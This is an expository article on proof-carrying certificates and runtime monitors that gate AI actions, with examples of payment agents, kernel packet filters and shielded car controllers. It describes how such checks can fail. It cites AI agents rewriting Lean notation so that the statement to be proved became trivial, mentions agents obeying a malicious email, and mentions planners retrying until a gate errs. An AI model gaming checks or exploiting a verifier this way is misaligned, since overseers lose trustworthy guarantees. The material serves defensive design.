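# Proof-carrying certificates for AI actions: what they guarantee and where verifying the verifier leads

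## What it means to admit an action by certificate

A proof-carrying certificate is evidence that an AI system supplies with a proposed action, in a form that a simple program, called the checker, can check before the action runs. The evidence is usually a formal proof, which is a chain of steps in a logical language, each following from earlier steps by fixed rules. The checker reads the proof and accepts or rejects it. Another component, the gate, controls whatever the action needs (a bank credential, a database password, the motors of a machine) and runs the action only after the checker has accepted its certificate.

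The idea goes back to proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique that let a computer run a stranger's program safely. Researchers have taken it up again because AI systems now spend money and send documents for people who cannot inspect how those systems reach their decisions. Plain English instructions may make such a system more likely to behave, but they cannot stop it from misbehaving. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that an agent may make a mistake, follow instructions in a malicious email, or work for a company whose interests differ from the client's. A gate that requires proof handles all three cases the same way, because the check does not depend on why the agent proposed the action.

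### Finding a proof and checking one

The arrangement works because finding a proof is often much harder than checking one. The search can take guesswork, specialised tools and a lot of computing time, while the checker only has to confirm that each step of the finished proof follows the rules. An untrusted producer can therefore find the proof and a small trusted checker can verify it, without anyone needing to know how the producer works.

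Ordinary software has used the same division since the 1990s, in what are called certifying algorithms. Suppose a program must decide whether a group of people can be split into two teams with no two friends on the same team. If the answer is yes, the program also returns the two teams, and a checker looks at each pair of friends once to confirm that they are on different teams. If the answer is no, it returns a ring of an odd number of people, each friends with the next, which makes such a split impossible. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes the general form, in which the checker receives the input, the output and the certificate, and accepts if the certificate proves that the output is correct for that input.

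*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes a software library that its developers rebuilt on this principle, so that a wrong answer goes unnoticed only if the program producing it errs and the checker also misses the invalid certificate. This is reassuring as long as the program's mistakes are accidents. But an AI system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find exactly the inputs where the checker is wrong, and then the two failures are no longer independent. The checker's correctness therefore matters more for AI actions than for a graph library.

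*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) restates the roles for AI agents in a way that fits most of the field. The consumer specifies what must hold, and the agent supplies an action and a certificate. The verifier does not re-run the agent's whole computation, and the scheme does not restrict how the agent is built.

Before an action can be judged, somebody has to write a formal specification, which states what must hold, and a formal environment model, which describes what an action can cause. An action is admissible when every outcome that the environment model allows satisfies the specification.

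A gate is sound if it never runs an inadmissible action, and complete if it never refuses an admissible one. A checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. If the checker is sound and the gate always gives it the right statement to check, the gate is safe relative to its model, even if it refuses many admissible actions. A gate that refuses every action is therefore sound, although it has no practical use.

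A gate that admits some actions may still refuse harmless ones, which is a real concern. Ciliberto and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide every statement in a rich logic, and that an agent may not find an existing proof in time. A cautious environment model with outcomes that never occur in practice also makes harmless actions impossible to prove safe. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore want any evaluation to report completed tasks alongside violations and refusals, so that a gate cannot score well by refusing everything. Refusal is also safe only where doing nothing is safe. Failing to book a hotel wastes time, but a car that receives no admissible steering command keeps moving and could crash.

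### The model, the rule and the single action

The claim that an AI system is "verified" can mean quite different things, depending on what somebody proved something about.

A proof about the AI model would have to show that the network never produces a harmful action on any input. This would require a formal description of a very large learned system and everything it could encounter, and the proof might not hold after the next round of training. A proof about a general rule does not involve the network. An engineer writes a rule such as "no single payment above 50" and proves once that every action it permits satisfies the specification, and a program then applies the rule. A proof about one proposed action covers only that action, such as a single payment, given the account's current state.

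Most certificate schemes for AI agents certify individual actions, and a travel example from Ciliberto and colleagues shows one reason why. A family has 2,000 euros for three hotel nights. A rule that caps each night at 600 euros is safe, since three nights then cost at most 1,800. But it also rules out paying 900 for the first night and 500 for each of the other two, even though the total of 1,900 is within budget. An agent that proves its bookings one at a time can follow that plan.

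A better rule would fix this case, but Ciliberto and colleagues prove that where admissibility is undecidable, any safe rule that a program can always apply must refuse at least one admissible action. Undecidable means that no program can correctly determine, in every case, whether an action is admissible. A checker avoids this limit because it only has to decide whether the proof it is given is valid, not whether the action is admissible.

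The drawback is that the agent must find a proof for every action, whereas the engineer proved the rule once. A proof about an action also provides no information about the agent's character. The guarantee holds even if the agent is trying to steal the money, provided that the agent can act only through the gate.

### A payment of 196, and four ways to break it

For example, an agent might pay bills from a budget of 500, of which it has already spent 300. The specification's only requirement is that total spending, including fees, never exceeds 500. The only assumption in the environment model is that the payment provider adds a fee of at most 2%. The agent proposes to pay 196.

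If the fee rate is f, the total afterwards is 300 + 196 × (1 + f). This grows with f, so the worst case is f = 0.02, which gives

300 + 199.92 = 499.92 ≤ 500.

The payment is admissible, and those two steps are the certificate. A payment of 197 is not admissible, because the worst case comes to 500.94. It would fit the budget at a fee of 1%, but the proof has to cover every fee that the model allows. This example is so small that a checker could do the sum without a certificate, but it shows all the parts at once, including the ones that can fail.

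If the real fee is 5%, the payment costs 205.80 and the total is 505.80. The environment model was wrong, although the proof was correct and the checker worked properly. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a payment ledger that avoids guessing the fee rate. The provider issues a payment instruction with a hard limit that includes fees, as with a single-use virtual card, and the gate's own software records the full limit as spent before the provider issues the instruction. The budget then holds at any fee rate, as long as the provider honours the limit. That is still an assumption about a service that neither party built, but a named company can be held accountable for it.

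If the fee is 2% again but another payment lands between check and execution, the budget can still be broken. The proof left a margin of 0.08, so a payment of ten cents is enough. The fee model is right, but the record of 300 spent, which was true when the agent read it, is now false. This violates fidelity, the requirement that the formal state remain a true description of the world while the system runs. One remedy is to freeze the account during the check. Ciliberto and colleagues instead require a proof that covers every state the system could reach, according to the model, within an agreed number of intervening steps. Allowing more steps gives the agent more time to find a proof, but it also makes the statement harder to prove because the proof must cover more states.

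The agent can also stay within budget and still pay a thief. The specification does not restrict whom the agent may pay, so if a fraudulent email supplies the account number, the payment of 196 goes through with a valid certificate. A specification is adequate if satisfying it is enough for the safety people want, and this one is not. Adding a list of approved payees fixes this case but does not address duplicate invoices or goods that never arrive. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest software that searches for outcomes that satisfy the specification but are plainly unwanted, so that people can look at them before signing. They do not claim to have shown that this works.

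Finally, the checker may have a bug. For example, it might mishandle decimal points and accept the certificate for 196 as a certificate for 1,960, which would make the worst-case total 2,299.20. Unlike a wrong fee assumption, which affects payments, an unsound checker casts doubt on every certificate it has accepted. A similar failure occurs when a correct checker receives the wrong statement. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents submitted proofs in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and altered the notation so that the statement to be proved became trivial. In their design, the gate's software builds the statement and takes only the proof from the agent.

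The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to provide its stated guarantee. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a computer-assisted result about sorting, uses the term for all the software, specifications and proofs that people must check by hand to verify the result fully. A payment agent has a larger trusted base, which includes the checker, the software that forms the statement, the fee assumption, the record of past spending, the custody of the bank credentials, and the compiler and processor underneath. It excludes the AI system, which is the purpose of using certificates.

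### Who vouches for the checker

Somebody could prove the checker correct, but another program would then have to check that proof, and a compiler would have to translate both programs faithfully. This is the audit regress, in which whatever is used to verify a system must itself be verified. Philosophers call the general problem the Münchhausen trilemma. A chain of justification can stop at something people accept on other grounds, go in a circle, or continue without end.

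In practice, nearly everyone stops verifying the verifiers at some point. The developers in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* stopped at the checkers, which they considered simple enough to be evidently correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* sets out a method for proving such checkers correct, which moves the stopping point to the tools that verify them. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, has a category for verifiers that people accept without justification, as mathematicians accept an axiom. That description is too harsh for most real stopping points, because when many people have read and used a short program for years, there is some evidence that it is correct, even if there is no proof.

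Verification becomes circular when the checker certifies itself. A failed self-check would be informative, but a pass is weak evidence because, as Yampolskiy observes, the checker may contain an error that causes it to report that it is correct.

The endless chain appears in proposals to have AI systems supervise other AI systems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a finite tower of such supervisors always has an uncertified top, and that an infinite one never reaches a certified base. The formal argument concerns supervisors that are themselves general AI systems, each with the same undecidable questions hanging over it. It does not carry over directly to a small program that compares proof steps with a list of rules. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) locates the trouble more exactly, I think rightly

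A chain of evaluators lacks grounding, even when it is short, because each step relies on an evaluator that nobody has certified as adequate.

Each independent check increases confidence but never brings certainty, so adding checks doesn't end the regress. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician Calude and colleagues, who note that if one checking agent is added after another, the agents eventually run out, and "in principle, they could all have made a mistake". Ciliberto and colleagues point out that if the gate requires several checkers to accept the same statement, the combination is sound as long as at least one of them is sound and the software combines their verdicts correctly.

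The benefit of this requirement depends on how independent the checkers are. If two of them each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million. But if both teams misread the same rule of the logic, the second checker won't catch the proofs that exploit that mistake. The requirement also reduces completeness somewhat, because a bug in any one checker can block a valid proof. No number of checkers would have caught the 5% fee or the missing list of payees.

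The payment example leaves four questions to put to any scheme that admits actions by certificate:

1. What exactly does the certificate prove? For the payment, it was a bound on total spending, and nothing about whether the bill was genuine.
2. About which model of the world does it prove this? The bound held for fees of up to 2%.
3. What keeps the proof valid when the world changes? Sometimes the answer is a lock or a margin. Often it is re-certification, which means producing or checking certificates again after the system, the specification or the environment has changed.
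4. Who vouches for the checker? Anyone can ask this again of whatever the answer is, so the designers have to choose a place to stop, and each choice has its own cost.

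## Proof-carrying code: the packet filter and its trusted base

An operating system's kernel can access all of a computer's memory, so a faulty program running inside it can crash the machine or read anyone's data. Some small programs still have good reason to run there, such as packet filters. Data travels over a network in small blocks called packets, and a program that monitors the network usually needs only some of them. It gives the kernel a short routine, the filter, which selects which arriving packets the program receives. The filter runs on every packet, so speed matters, and it is fastest as machine code that the kernel runs directly.

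In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that whoever supplies machine code should also supply a proof that it is safe. They called the package proof-carrying code, a name that some agent systems have since borrowed for other kinds of certificate. Here, the action that needs a certificate is loading the packet filter. Once the kernel has accepted the proof, the filter can run millions of times without another check.

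### From machine code to a statement to prove

The kernel's designer first publishes what Necula and Lee call a safety policy, which combines a specification with an environment model. It includes a precondition, which the kernel ensures is true whenever it calls the filter, and the logical rules and axioms that proofs may use. It also includes a verification-condition generator, a program that turns machine code into a logical statement that, if true, means the code is safe.

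A packet filter may read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, but it may write only to the scratch memory. It must leave certain registers (storage slots inside the processor) untouched. It may also jump only forwards in its own code, so it always finishes. According to the precondition, register r1 holds the packet's address and register r2 holds its length, which is at least 64 bytes because Ethernet packets are never shorter. The precondition also describes which parts of the packet the filter may read:

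for every i with 0 ≤ i < r2 and i divisible by 8, readable(r1 + i).

The generator starts at the end of the filter and works backwards. At the last instruction the condition is simply "true", because the specification requires nothing of the filter's answer. Each earlier instruction then changes the condition. For an instruction that reads memory at address s + n and puts the result in register d, the rule is

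condition before the read = readable(s + n) and Q[d := contents of memory at s + n],

where Q is the condition for the rest of the program. The first part requires that the read be allowed. The second part is whatever the later instructions need, with the value just read substituted for d. An addition only makes a substitution, since adding two numbers cannot damage memory. A branch produces one condition for each path.

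Suppose a filter's only memory access is a read at r1 + 8. The full statement is then that, for all register values and memory contents, the precondition implies readable(r1 + 8). To prove it, take i = 8, which is divisible by 8 and less than r2 because r2 is at least 64. A filter that read at r1 + 64 would have no such proof, because the shortest packet ends at offset 63. The programmer could fix this by making the filter test the packet's length first. The condition would then require the read to be safe only for packets that pass the test.

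The producer runs the generator on the code to get the statement to prove, proves it, and sends the proof with the code. The kernel runs the generator again on the code it receives, instead of trusting the producer's statement, and checks that the proof establishes the result. If someone alters the code in transit, the statement will almost certainly change and the proof will no longer establish it. If someone alters both the code and the proof so that they still match, the new code is also safe. Necula and Lee point out that a digital signature offers no such protection, because people can sign unsafe programs too.

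The proof checker was about five pages of C. Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a language in which checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type. They thought the algorithm was simple enough that suspicious programmers could implement it themselves.

### Four filters against the alternatives

For their main experiment, Necula and Lee wrote four filters for the DEC Alpha processor by hand in assembly language, a readable form of machine code. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are network protocols, and a port number identifies the program a TCP packet is meant for. The size includes the code, the proof and a table that the checker uses to read the proof.

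| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Total size (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. When the proof-finding program needed no help, it took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times longer than checking it took. Necula and Lee admit that this program was a toy. It sometimes got stuck until a person supplied a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero.

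They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The proof-carrying filters were about ten times faster than those of the BSD Packet Filter, the standard method at the time, which used an interpreter that checked each memory access as it happened. They were also about 25% faster than filters made with Software Fault Isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code itself, although the comparison let those filters read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory regardless of the packet's length.

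Filters written in Modula-3, a memory-safe programming language, were also slower. One reason was that the programmer could not tell the Modula-3 compiler that every packet has at least 64 bytes, so the compiled filter repeatedly checked bounds that could be proved once.

Checking the proof took longer than starting up any of the alternatives. The proof-carrying version of Filter 4 made up the lost time after 1,200 packets against the BSD filter, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against Software Fault Isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took under half a minute.

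A 25% gain over inserted checks would be a weak reason to start writing proofs, and Necula and Lee put more weight on the range of rules that a proof can cover. They describe a kernel table in which a user's code may change a data word only if a tag stored beside it is not zero. Software Fault Isolation can keep code within a region of memory, but it cannot enforce a rule that depends on the tag. The proof that a seven-instruction program obeyed this rule took 1.4 milliseconds to check.

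None of the four filters contained a loop. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction routine that uses a loop to compute a checksum for IP packets. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they had to hand-write the loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. They considered this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically for general machine code.

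### A safe filter can still be a wrong filter

An accepted filter cannot read or write outside its permitted memory, and it always finishes. The certificate does not cover which packets the filter accepts, so a filter that rejects everything would pass, and so would one that looks for the wrong port.

Filter 4 shows how easily a provably safe filter could be wrong. To find the port number, it must calculate the length of the packet's header, and Necula and Lee reduced this calculation to a shift by 46 bits, a mask and an addition. If they had typed 45 instead, the filter would have looked for the port in the wrong place, but the read could still have been provably safe as long as the address stayed inside the packet. The specification is adequate for the kernel's owner, who wants the machine to keep running, but it doesn't assure the person waiting for packets that the filter will select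 the right ones.

New traffic cannot invalidate the proof, because the proof covers every packet and every register value that the precondition allows. In the payment example, by contrast, a second payment was enough to make the recorded balance false. But if a new version of the kernel began to pass on packets shorter than 64 bytes, some filters would read past the end of a packet, even though every old proof would still be logically valid. Producers would have to re-certify their filters against the new precondition.

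Necula and Lee also proved that the method works as intended on a simplified description of the Alpha processor. Unlike the real processor, the simplified one runs a safety check before each memory access and stops if the check fails. They proved that a certified program never fails a check, so it can run on the real processor without them. The description leaves out caches, timing and interrupts. Necula and Lee judged that a complete description would be too complicated for anyone to trust.

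### What the kernel still had to trust

The checker is small, at five pages of C, but the kernel's owner also has to trust the condition generator and the published rules. Both grew once people applied the method to larger programs. Special J, a compiler built on Necula and Lee's approach, turned Java programs into machine code with proofs attached. Its condition generator alone was 23,000 lines of C, according to Appel's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001).

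A bug in the generator makes both sides work on the wrong statement. If the generator left out the readable(s + n) requirement for one rarely used kind of read instruction, a program could use that instruction to read a password from kernel memory, and a correct checker would still accept the program's proof.

The typing rules were another risk, because the checker took them as given. A Java program uses pointers, which are addresses of other data, so a safety proof must track what each pointer leads to. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* used rules about machine memory to do this. Under one of them, as Appel presents it, if x points to a pair of values, the value at address x has the first type and the value at x + 1 has the second. The designers of such systems had proved their rules sound by hand, sometimes only in a simplified version.

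Rules for objects are harder to get right than rules for pairs. In a language such as Java, an object is a bundle of data with a pointer to a table of the routines that work on it. To call a routine, the program looks it up in the object's table and passes it the object. *Typed compilation of objects* (League, 2003) shows that if the program takes the routine from one object but passes it a different one, the routine may treat the contents of a slot as an address when the second object keeps an ordinary number there, such as 78.

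Both objects can have the same declared type in the source program, so a rule based only on declared types would accept the call. A sound rule must also require the object to have the same actual class as the one that supplied the routine. If a designer overlooked this, a producer could build a formally valid proof for a program that breaks memory safety.

### Proofs from the machine's own instructions

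Appel's remedy, foundational proof-carrying code, removes the condition generator and the built-in typing rules from the trusted base. What remains is a general logic, a few axioms of arithmetic, and a definition of what each processor instruction does. If r stands for the registers and m for memory, an instruction that loads register i from address r(j) + c has this definition:

new r(i) = m(r(j) + c), and readable(r(j) + c), and all other registers and all of memory stay the same.

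If the address is not readable, no new state satisfies the definition, so the formal machine has no next step. A program is safe if it never reaches a state without a next step. The safety requirement that the generator used to insert is now part of the instruction's definition, where a person can read it.

The producer may still use typing rules, but has to prove each one. A type becomes a set of values that the machine can hold, and a typing rule, such as the one for pairs, becomes a theorem about memory. An unsound rule can be accepted only if the logic, the definitions or the checker is faulty. The kernel's owner no longer has to choose one type system for everybody, because a producer can supply a new one with its proof.

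*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) measured how far this reduces the trusted base. It put Special J at 36,000 lines, which is at the low end for Java systems. *JVM TCB* (Appel and Wang, 2002) had found between 36,000 and 229,000 lines in the Java virtual machines it measured. The new system, for the Sparc processor, needed 2,668 lines, 803 of C and 1,865 of specification. The comparison somewhat overstates the reduction, because the 2,668 lines don't include a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory in a language like Java.

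Appel and colleagues cite a rate of about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in early web browsers that ran Java. At that rate, 36,000 lines would contain about twelve such bugs and 2,668 lines about one. These estimates are rough, since code written for close inspection should have fewer bugs per line than a 1990s browser.

Most of the remaining trust lies in the specification, and 1,465 of its lines describe the processor. An error in those lines would mean that the proofs are about a processor that doesn't exist. The notation also affected how much had to be trusted. The researchers first wrote the specification in a shorthand that relied on software to fill in details. Keeping the shorthand would have added about 5,000 lines of software to the trusted base, and using the software to write out the details would have produced an 11,000-line specification. They instead rewrote it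 by hand in full detail, which added only 124 lines.

The proofs took years to write. By 2001 the group had about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs, and Appel reports that they had been stuck for over a year on one problem, how to model data that a program can change after creating it. Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a history of the project, dates the main work from 1999 to 2005 and lists eight doctoral theses. The paper that combined the pieces came out in 2010.

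The proofs also became much larger. Appel and colleagues tested their checker on a collection of general theorems that ran to 287,285 lines when fully written out, and checking the types took 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz computer. In a planned extension, the checker would verify the general theorems once and then apply them as rules, so each new program could carry a much smaller certificate. A preliminary version of this extension required another 366 lines of C.

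The checker itself still had to be trusted. Appel and colleagues worried that an adversary could study a copy, find a bug and design a false proof to exploit it. The compiler that translates the checker could also be faulty or malicious. They noted that the compiled checker is only about 3,900 instructions long, so a determined person could compare it with the source code by hand. They could also run each proof through a second checker, but they had only one version of the specification, which made up about two thirds of the trusted base.

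They believed that any formal proof of the checker would have to rest on a larger trusted base than the one they already had, but they thought such a proof could still be useful as one more reason to trust the checker. They also suggested testing the specification. An engineer could build a simulator from the formal definitions of the Sparc instructions, run programs on it, and compare the results with those from a real Sparc.

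## Safety certificates for cars and other controlled machines

The Sparc specification described a manufactured processor with a published manual, whereas a safety proof for a car has to describe the tyres, the brakes and the road, which can change within a few metres.

A controller is a program that reads a machine's sensors and chooses its next command, often many times a second. Engineers can train one by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Training alone does not guarantee that the controller is safe, so engineers put a gate between it and the motors. They prove in advance that every command meeting a certain condition keeps the machine safe, and the gate checks each proposed command against that condition before the machine carries it out. If the command fails, the gate runs a simple fallback manoeuvre, such as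 full braking. The Simplex architecture of the 1990s paired an experimental controller with a highly reliable one in this way.

The gate is a fixed verifier that applies the same proved condition to every command. The controller does not supply a proof, whereas a programmer who writes a packet filter does.

### When a car may accelerate

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its controller issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. If the gate admits an acceleration, the car may speed up for a whole cycle before it can start to brake. With speed v, acceleration A, braking B and cycle time T, the distance it needs is

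vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

The first two terms are the distance the car covers during the cycle, and the last is its stopping distance from the new speed. Here these distances are 2.01 m and 34.00 m, so the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 36.0 m away. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) used a condition of this form for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed in response to the car in front.

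On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the same formula gives 70.0 m. A command to accelerate when the obstacle is 40 m away is therefore safe on the dry road but unsafe on the wet one. If the car accelerates for one cycle on the wet road and then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s. The proof is still valid for its environment model, but that model does not describe the wet road.

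Control engineers often express such a rule as a barrier certificate, a function whose sign marks the safe region. For an obstacle at distance d, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2B),

which is the distance left over if the car brakes now. The function must be zero or more wherever the car may start, and negative in every unsafe state, which here means any position past the obstacle. It must also be impossible for an admitted command to take h below zero. The 36.0 m rule is the same as requiring h to be at least zero at the end of the cycle.

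Full braking is a valid fallback because it keeps h constant: the distance and the stopping distance both shrink at rate v. But if the gate calculates h with B = 6 m/s² and the road allows only 3 m/s², h falls at rate v/2 during full braking, or 10 m/s at a speed of 20 m/s. h can then drop below zero even while the car is braking as hard as it can.

A shield is a gate of this kind around a reinforcement-learning system. The original shields covered systems with a finite number of states, such as a robot on a grid, where software can work out the safe actions in each state beforehand. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also uses the term for gates that engineers derive from proofs about continuous motion, such as that of a train that must choose between braking and accelerating.

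### Deriving monitors from a proof

An engineer who writes the gate's condition by hand may get it wrong, even if the safety proof is right. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives the condition from the verified model and proves the derivation correct. The model combines the controller's permitted choices with differential equations for the machine's motion. The method turns this model into a formula in ordinary arithmetic, which a program can evaluate on sensor readings.

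The main example is a water tank that must not overflow. If the water level is x, the maximum is m and the controller runs at least every ε seconds, the inflow f must satisfy f ≤ (m − x)/ε. Checking only that x ≤ m would be useless, because it would fail only after the tank had overflowed.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

- A controller monitor checks a command before it reaches the valves or motors. For the tank, it checks the limit on f.
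- A model monitor compares successive measurements and checks whether the model can explain the change. The new water level should equal the old level plus flow multiplied by elapsed time.
- A prediction monitor checks whether a command would remain safe until the next cycle if the real motion departed from the equations by up to a stated amount.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank with a faulty controller that ran every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor detected an unsafe command to fill the tank, and the fallback drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, slightly more water flowed in than the controller had commanded. The model monitor detected the excess at 14 seconds, and it was small enough for the fallback to keep the water level safe. A controller monitor alone would not have detected the excess, because the command itself was allowed.

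The monitors are much smaller than the proofs behind them. Mitsch and Platzer's safety proof for a ground robot took 3,350 steps, while the controller monitor derived from the robot's model contains 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators.

A monitor is also a program, so it needs checking too. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Mitsch and Platzer used, confines the code that can make a proof unsound to a small core. But its formulas use exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds. Mitsch and Platzer therefore replace each number with a small interval that is certain to contain it, which makes the monitor slightly stricter. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, which generates machine code from the verified model with a proof that the translation is correct. These tools move the end of the audit regress closer to the prover's core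 and the hardware, but the sensors must still be trusted.

### A warning that comes too late

Mitsch and Platzer warn that a safety proof guarantees nothing about a real machine that does not fit the model. A model monitor can detect the mismatch, but detecting it may not help, as the braking example shows.

Suppose the gate assumes a dry road but the road is wet, and the car is 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The gate allows two cycles of acceleration. The model monitor raises no alarm, because the car accelerates exactly as modelled and has not yet braked. The car is now 36.0 m from the obstacle at 20.4 m/s. A third cycle of acceleration would need 37.4 m, so the gate orders full braking.

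A tenth of a second later, the speed should be 19.8 m/s, but the sensor reads 20.1. The model monitor reports a violation at once. By then the car has 34 m left and needs 67 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. With a less accurate sensor, whose readings could each be off by 0.2 m/s, the 0.3 m/s gap might only be measurement error, and the monitor might have to wait several more cycles to report a violation.

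A bad command is easier to deal with than a bad model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that a gate can recover from a bad command by discarding it before it has any physical effect. But if the model is wrong because the road is slippery, the road has already affected the car by the time anyone can measure it.

Mitsch and Platzer's prediction monitor allows for such deviations only up to a stated bound, because no controller can guarantee safety against unlimited ones. It also predicts only one cycle ahead, while on a wet road the brakes stay weak for the whole stop. To cover that case, the designers would have to include weak braking in the model itself. The car would then need 70.0 m even on dry roads.

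### Learning inside the monitors

Fulton and Platzer used ModelPlex monitors to restrict a reinforcement-learning system while it learned to follow another car in simulation. As long as the model monitor found the motion consistent with the model, the system could choose only commands that the controller monitor accepted. After training, they tested this system and an ordinary learner from every starting state where a crash was avoidable. In another experiment, they made the simulation depart from the model by giving each step a 5% chance of moving the cars two units closer together.

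The table gives the number of starting states with each outcome after 100,000 training steps. "Lost the lead car" means the follower braked too often and fell behind.

| Simulated road | Learner | Crashed | Lost the lead car | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matches the model | Monitored | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random shifts | Monitored | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
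| Random shifts | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The zero in the first row agrees with their theorem that the monitored learner never reaches an unsafe state if the model is accurate. The experiment supports this safety claim much better than any claim about good driving, because the monitored learner followed the lead car steadily from less than 4% of starting states. The ordinary learner was also a weak driver to compare against, since it crashed from about 82% of them.

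No such theorem covers the five crashes in the third row. When the model monitor failed, Fulton and Platzer's algorithm let the learner try any action instead of using a fixed fallback, on the grounds that a model that had just proved wrong was a poor guide to which actions were safe. A variant that rewarded the learner for returning to states that fit the model did somewhat better. With shifts at half of all steps, it crashed from 34 starting states instead of 41.

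In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer replaced the single model with several candidates. The system takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and it removes any candidate that an observation contradicts. They proved that the system stays safe if one of the candidates is accurate.

In the braking example, the candidates could be a dry road and a wet one. At first, the car could accelerate only if the obstacle was at least 70.0 m away. If it briefly braked fully while the obstacle was still far away, its speed would drop by 0.6 m/s in one cycle on the dry road and by 0.3 m/s on the wet one. On a dry road, it could then discard the wet candidate and use the 36.0 m rule. A version of the algorithm deliberately looks for safe actions whose results distinguish the candidates.

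Fulton and Platzer tested the idea on cruise control with an unknown factor that scaled the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no safety violations and avoided 204 crashes that occurred with their 2018 method. But they translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proof did not cover the program that ran.

One of the candidate models must also be correct. Observations from an icy road would contradict both the dry and the wet model, so the system would discard both. The published algorithm would then allow every action, because "safe under every remaining candidate" is trivially true when none remain. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, but a real gate would need to raise an alarm when the list is empty.

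Engineers can generate more candidate models with what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its proof together. One update adds noise to the motion, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. This reduces the work of redoing proofs by hand, which can be a large part of the effort of keeping any verified system up to date.

### When the barrier is a neural network

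The function h for the car fits on one line. For a machine with many joints or a complicated response to its motors, engineers may not know a suitable function, so researchers train a neural network to serve as one. Training produces only a candidate, so someone still has to verify that the network has the properties of a barrier certificate in every relevant state, including states that never came up in training.

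This check is far harder than checking a finished proof. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact methods, which prove that no counterexample exists, can be difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. For example, dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for twelve.

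The more scalable alternative is bound propagation. The verifier takes a box of states and calculates, layer by layer, bounds on the network's output for every state in the box. If the worst value within those bounds satisfies the condition, every state in the box passes. The bounds can be too wide, though, so a sound verifier may reject a good certificate. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a method that treats the two terms in x − x as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

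*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers* tracks such dependencies while training a controller together with a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which the machine's nearby paths draw closer over time. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies bound propagation to barrier functions. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) addresses machines whose equations of motion are unknown, which makes the link between certificate and machine harder to establish.

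Even a perfect certificate depends on correct inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a run-time monitor is valid only if the representations it reads are correct. If a camera system reports that an obstacle is 80 m away when it is 40 m away, the braking rule gives the wrong answer even though its logic is correct.

### A guarantee that holds for any proposer

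In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked when a gate without access to the world's exact state can provide a guarantee that holds regardless of which system proposes the actions.

A common design uses a gate that tests each proposal separately, but this fails when a planner can keep submitting proposals until one is accepted. Suppose the gate wrongly accepts an unsafe proposal 5% of the time. If every proposal is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40 within ten tries and 0.92 within fifty. The planner need not be malicious, since many planners try again after a refusal.

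Wan and colleagues instead have the gate compute a set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal. The system may pick anything in the set, and any other choice triggers the fallback. They call an action viable if it satisfies the specification and leaves the fallback able to work. Their guarantee needs two main assumptions:

- The proposer has no route to the motors except through the gate, and it cannot loosen the gate's rules, for example by reporting high confidence.
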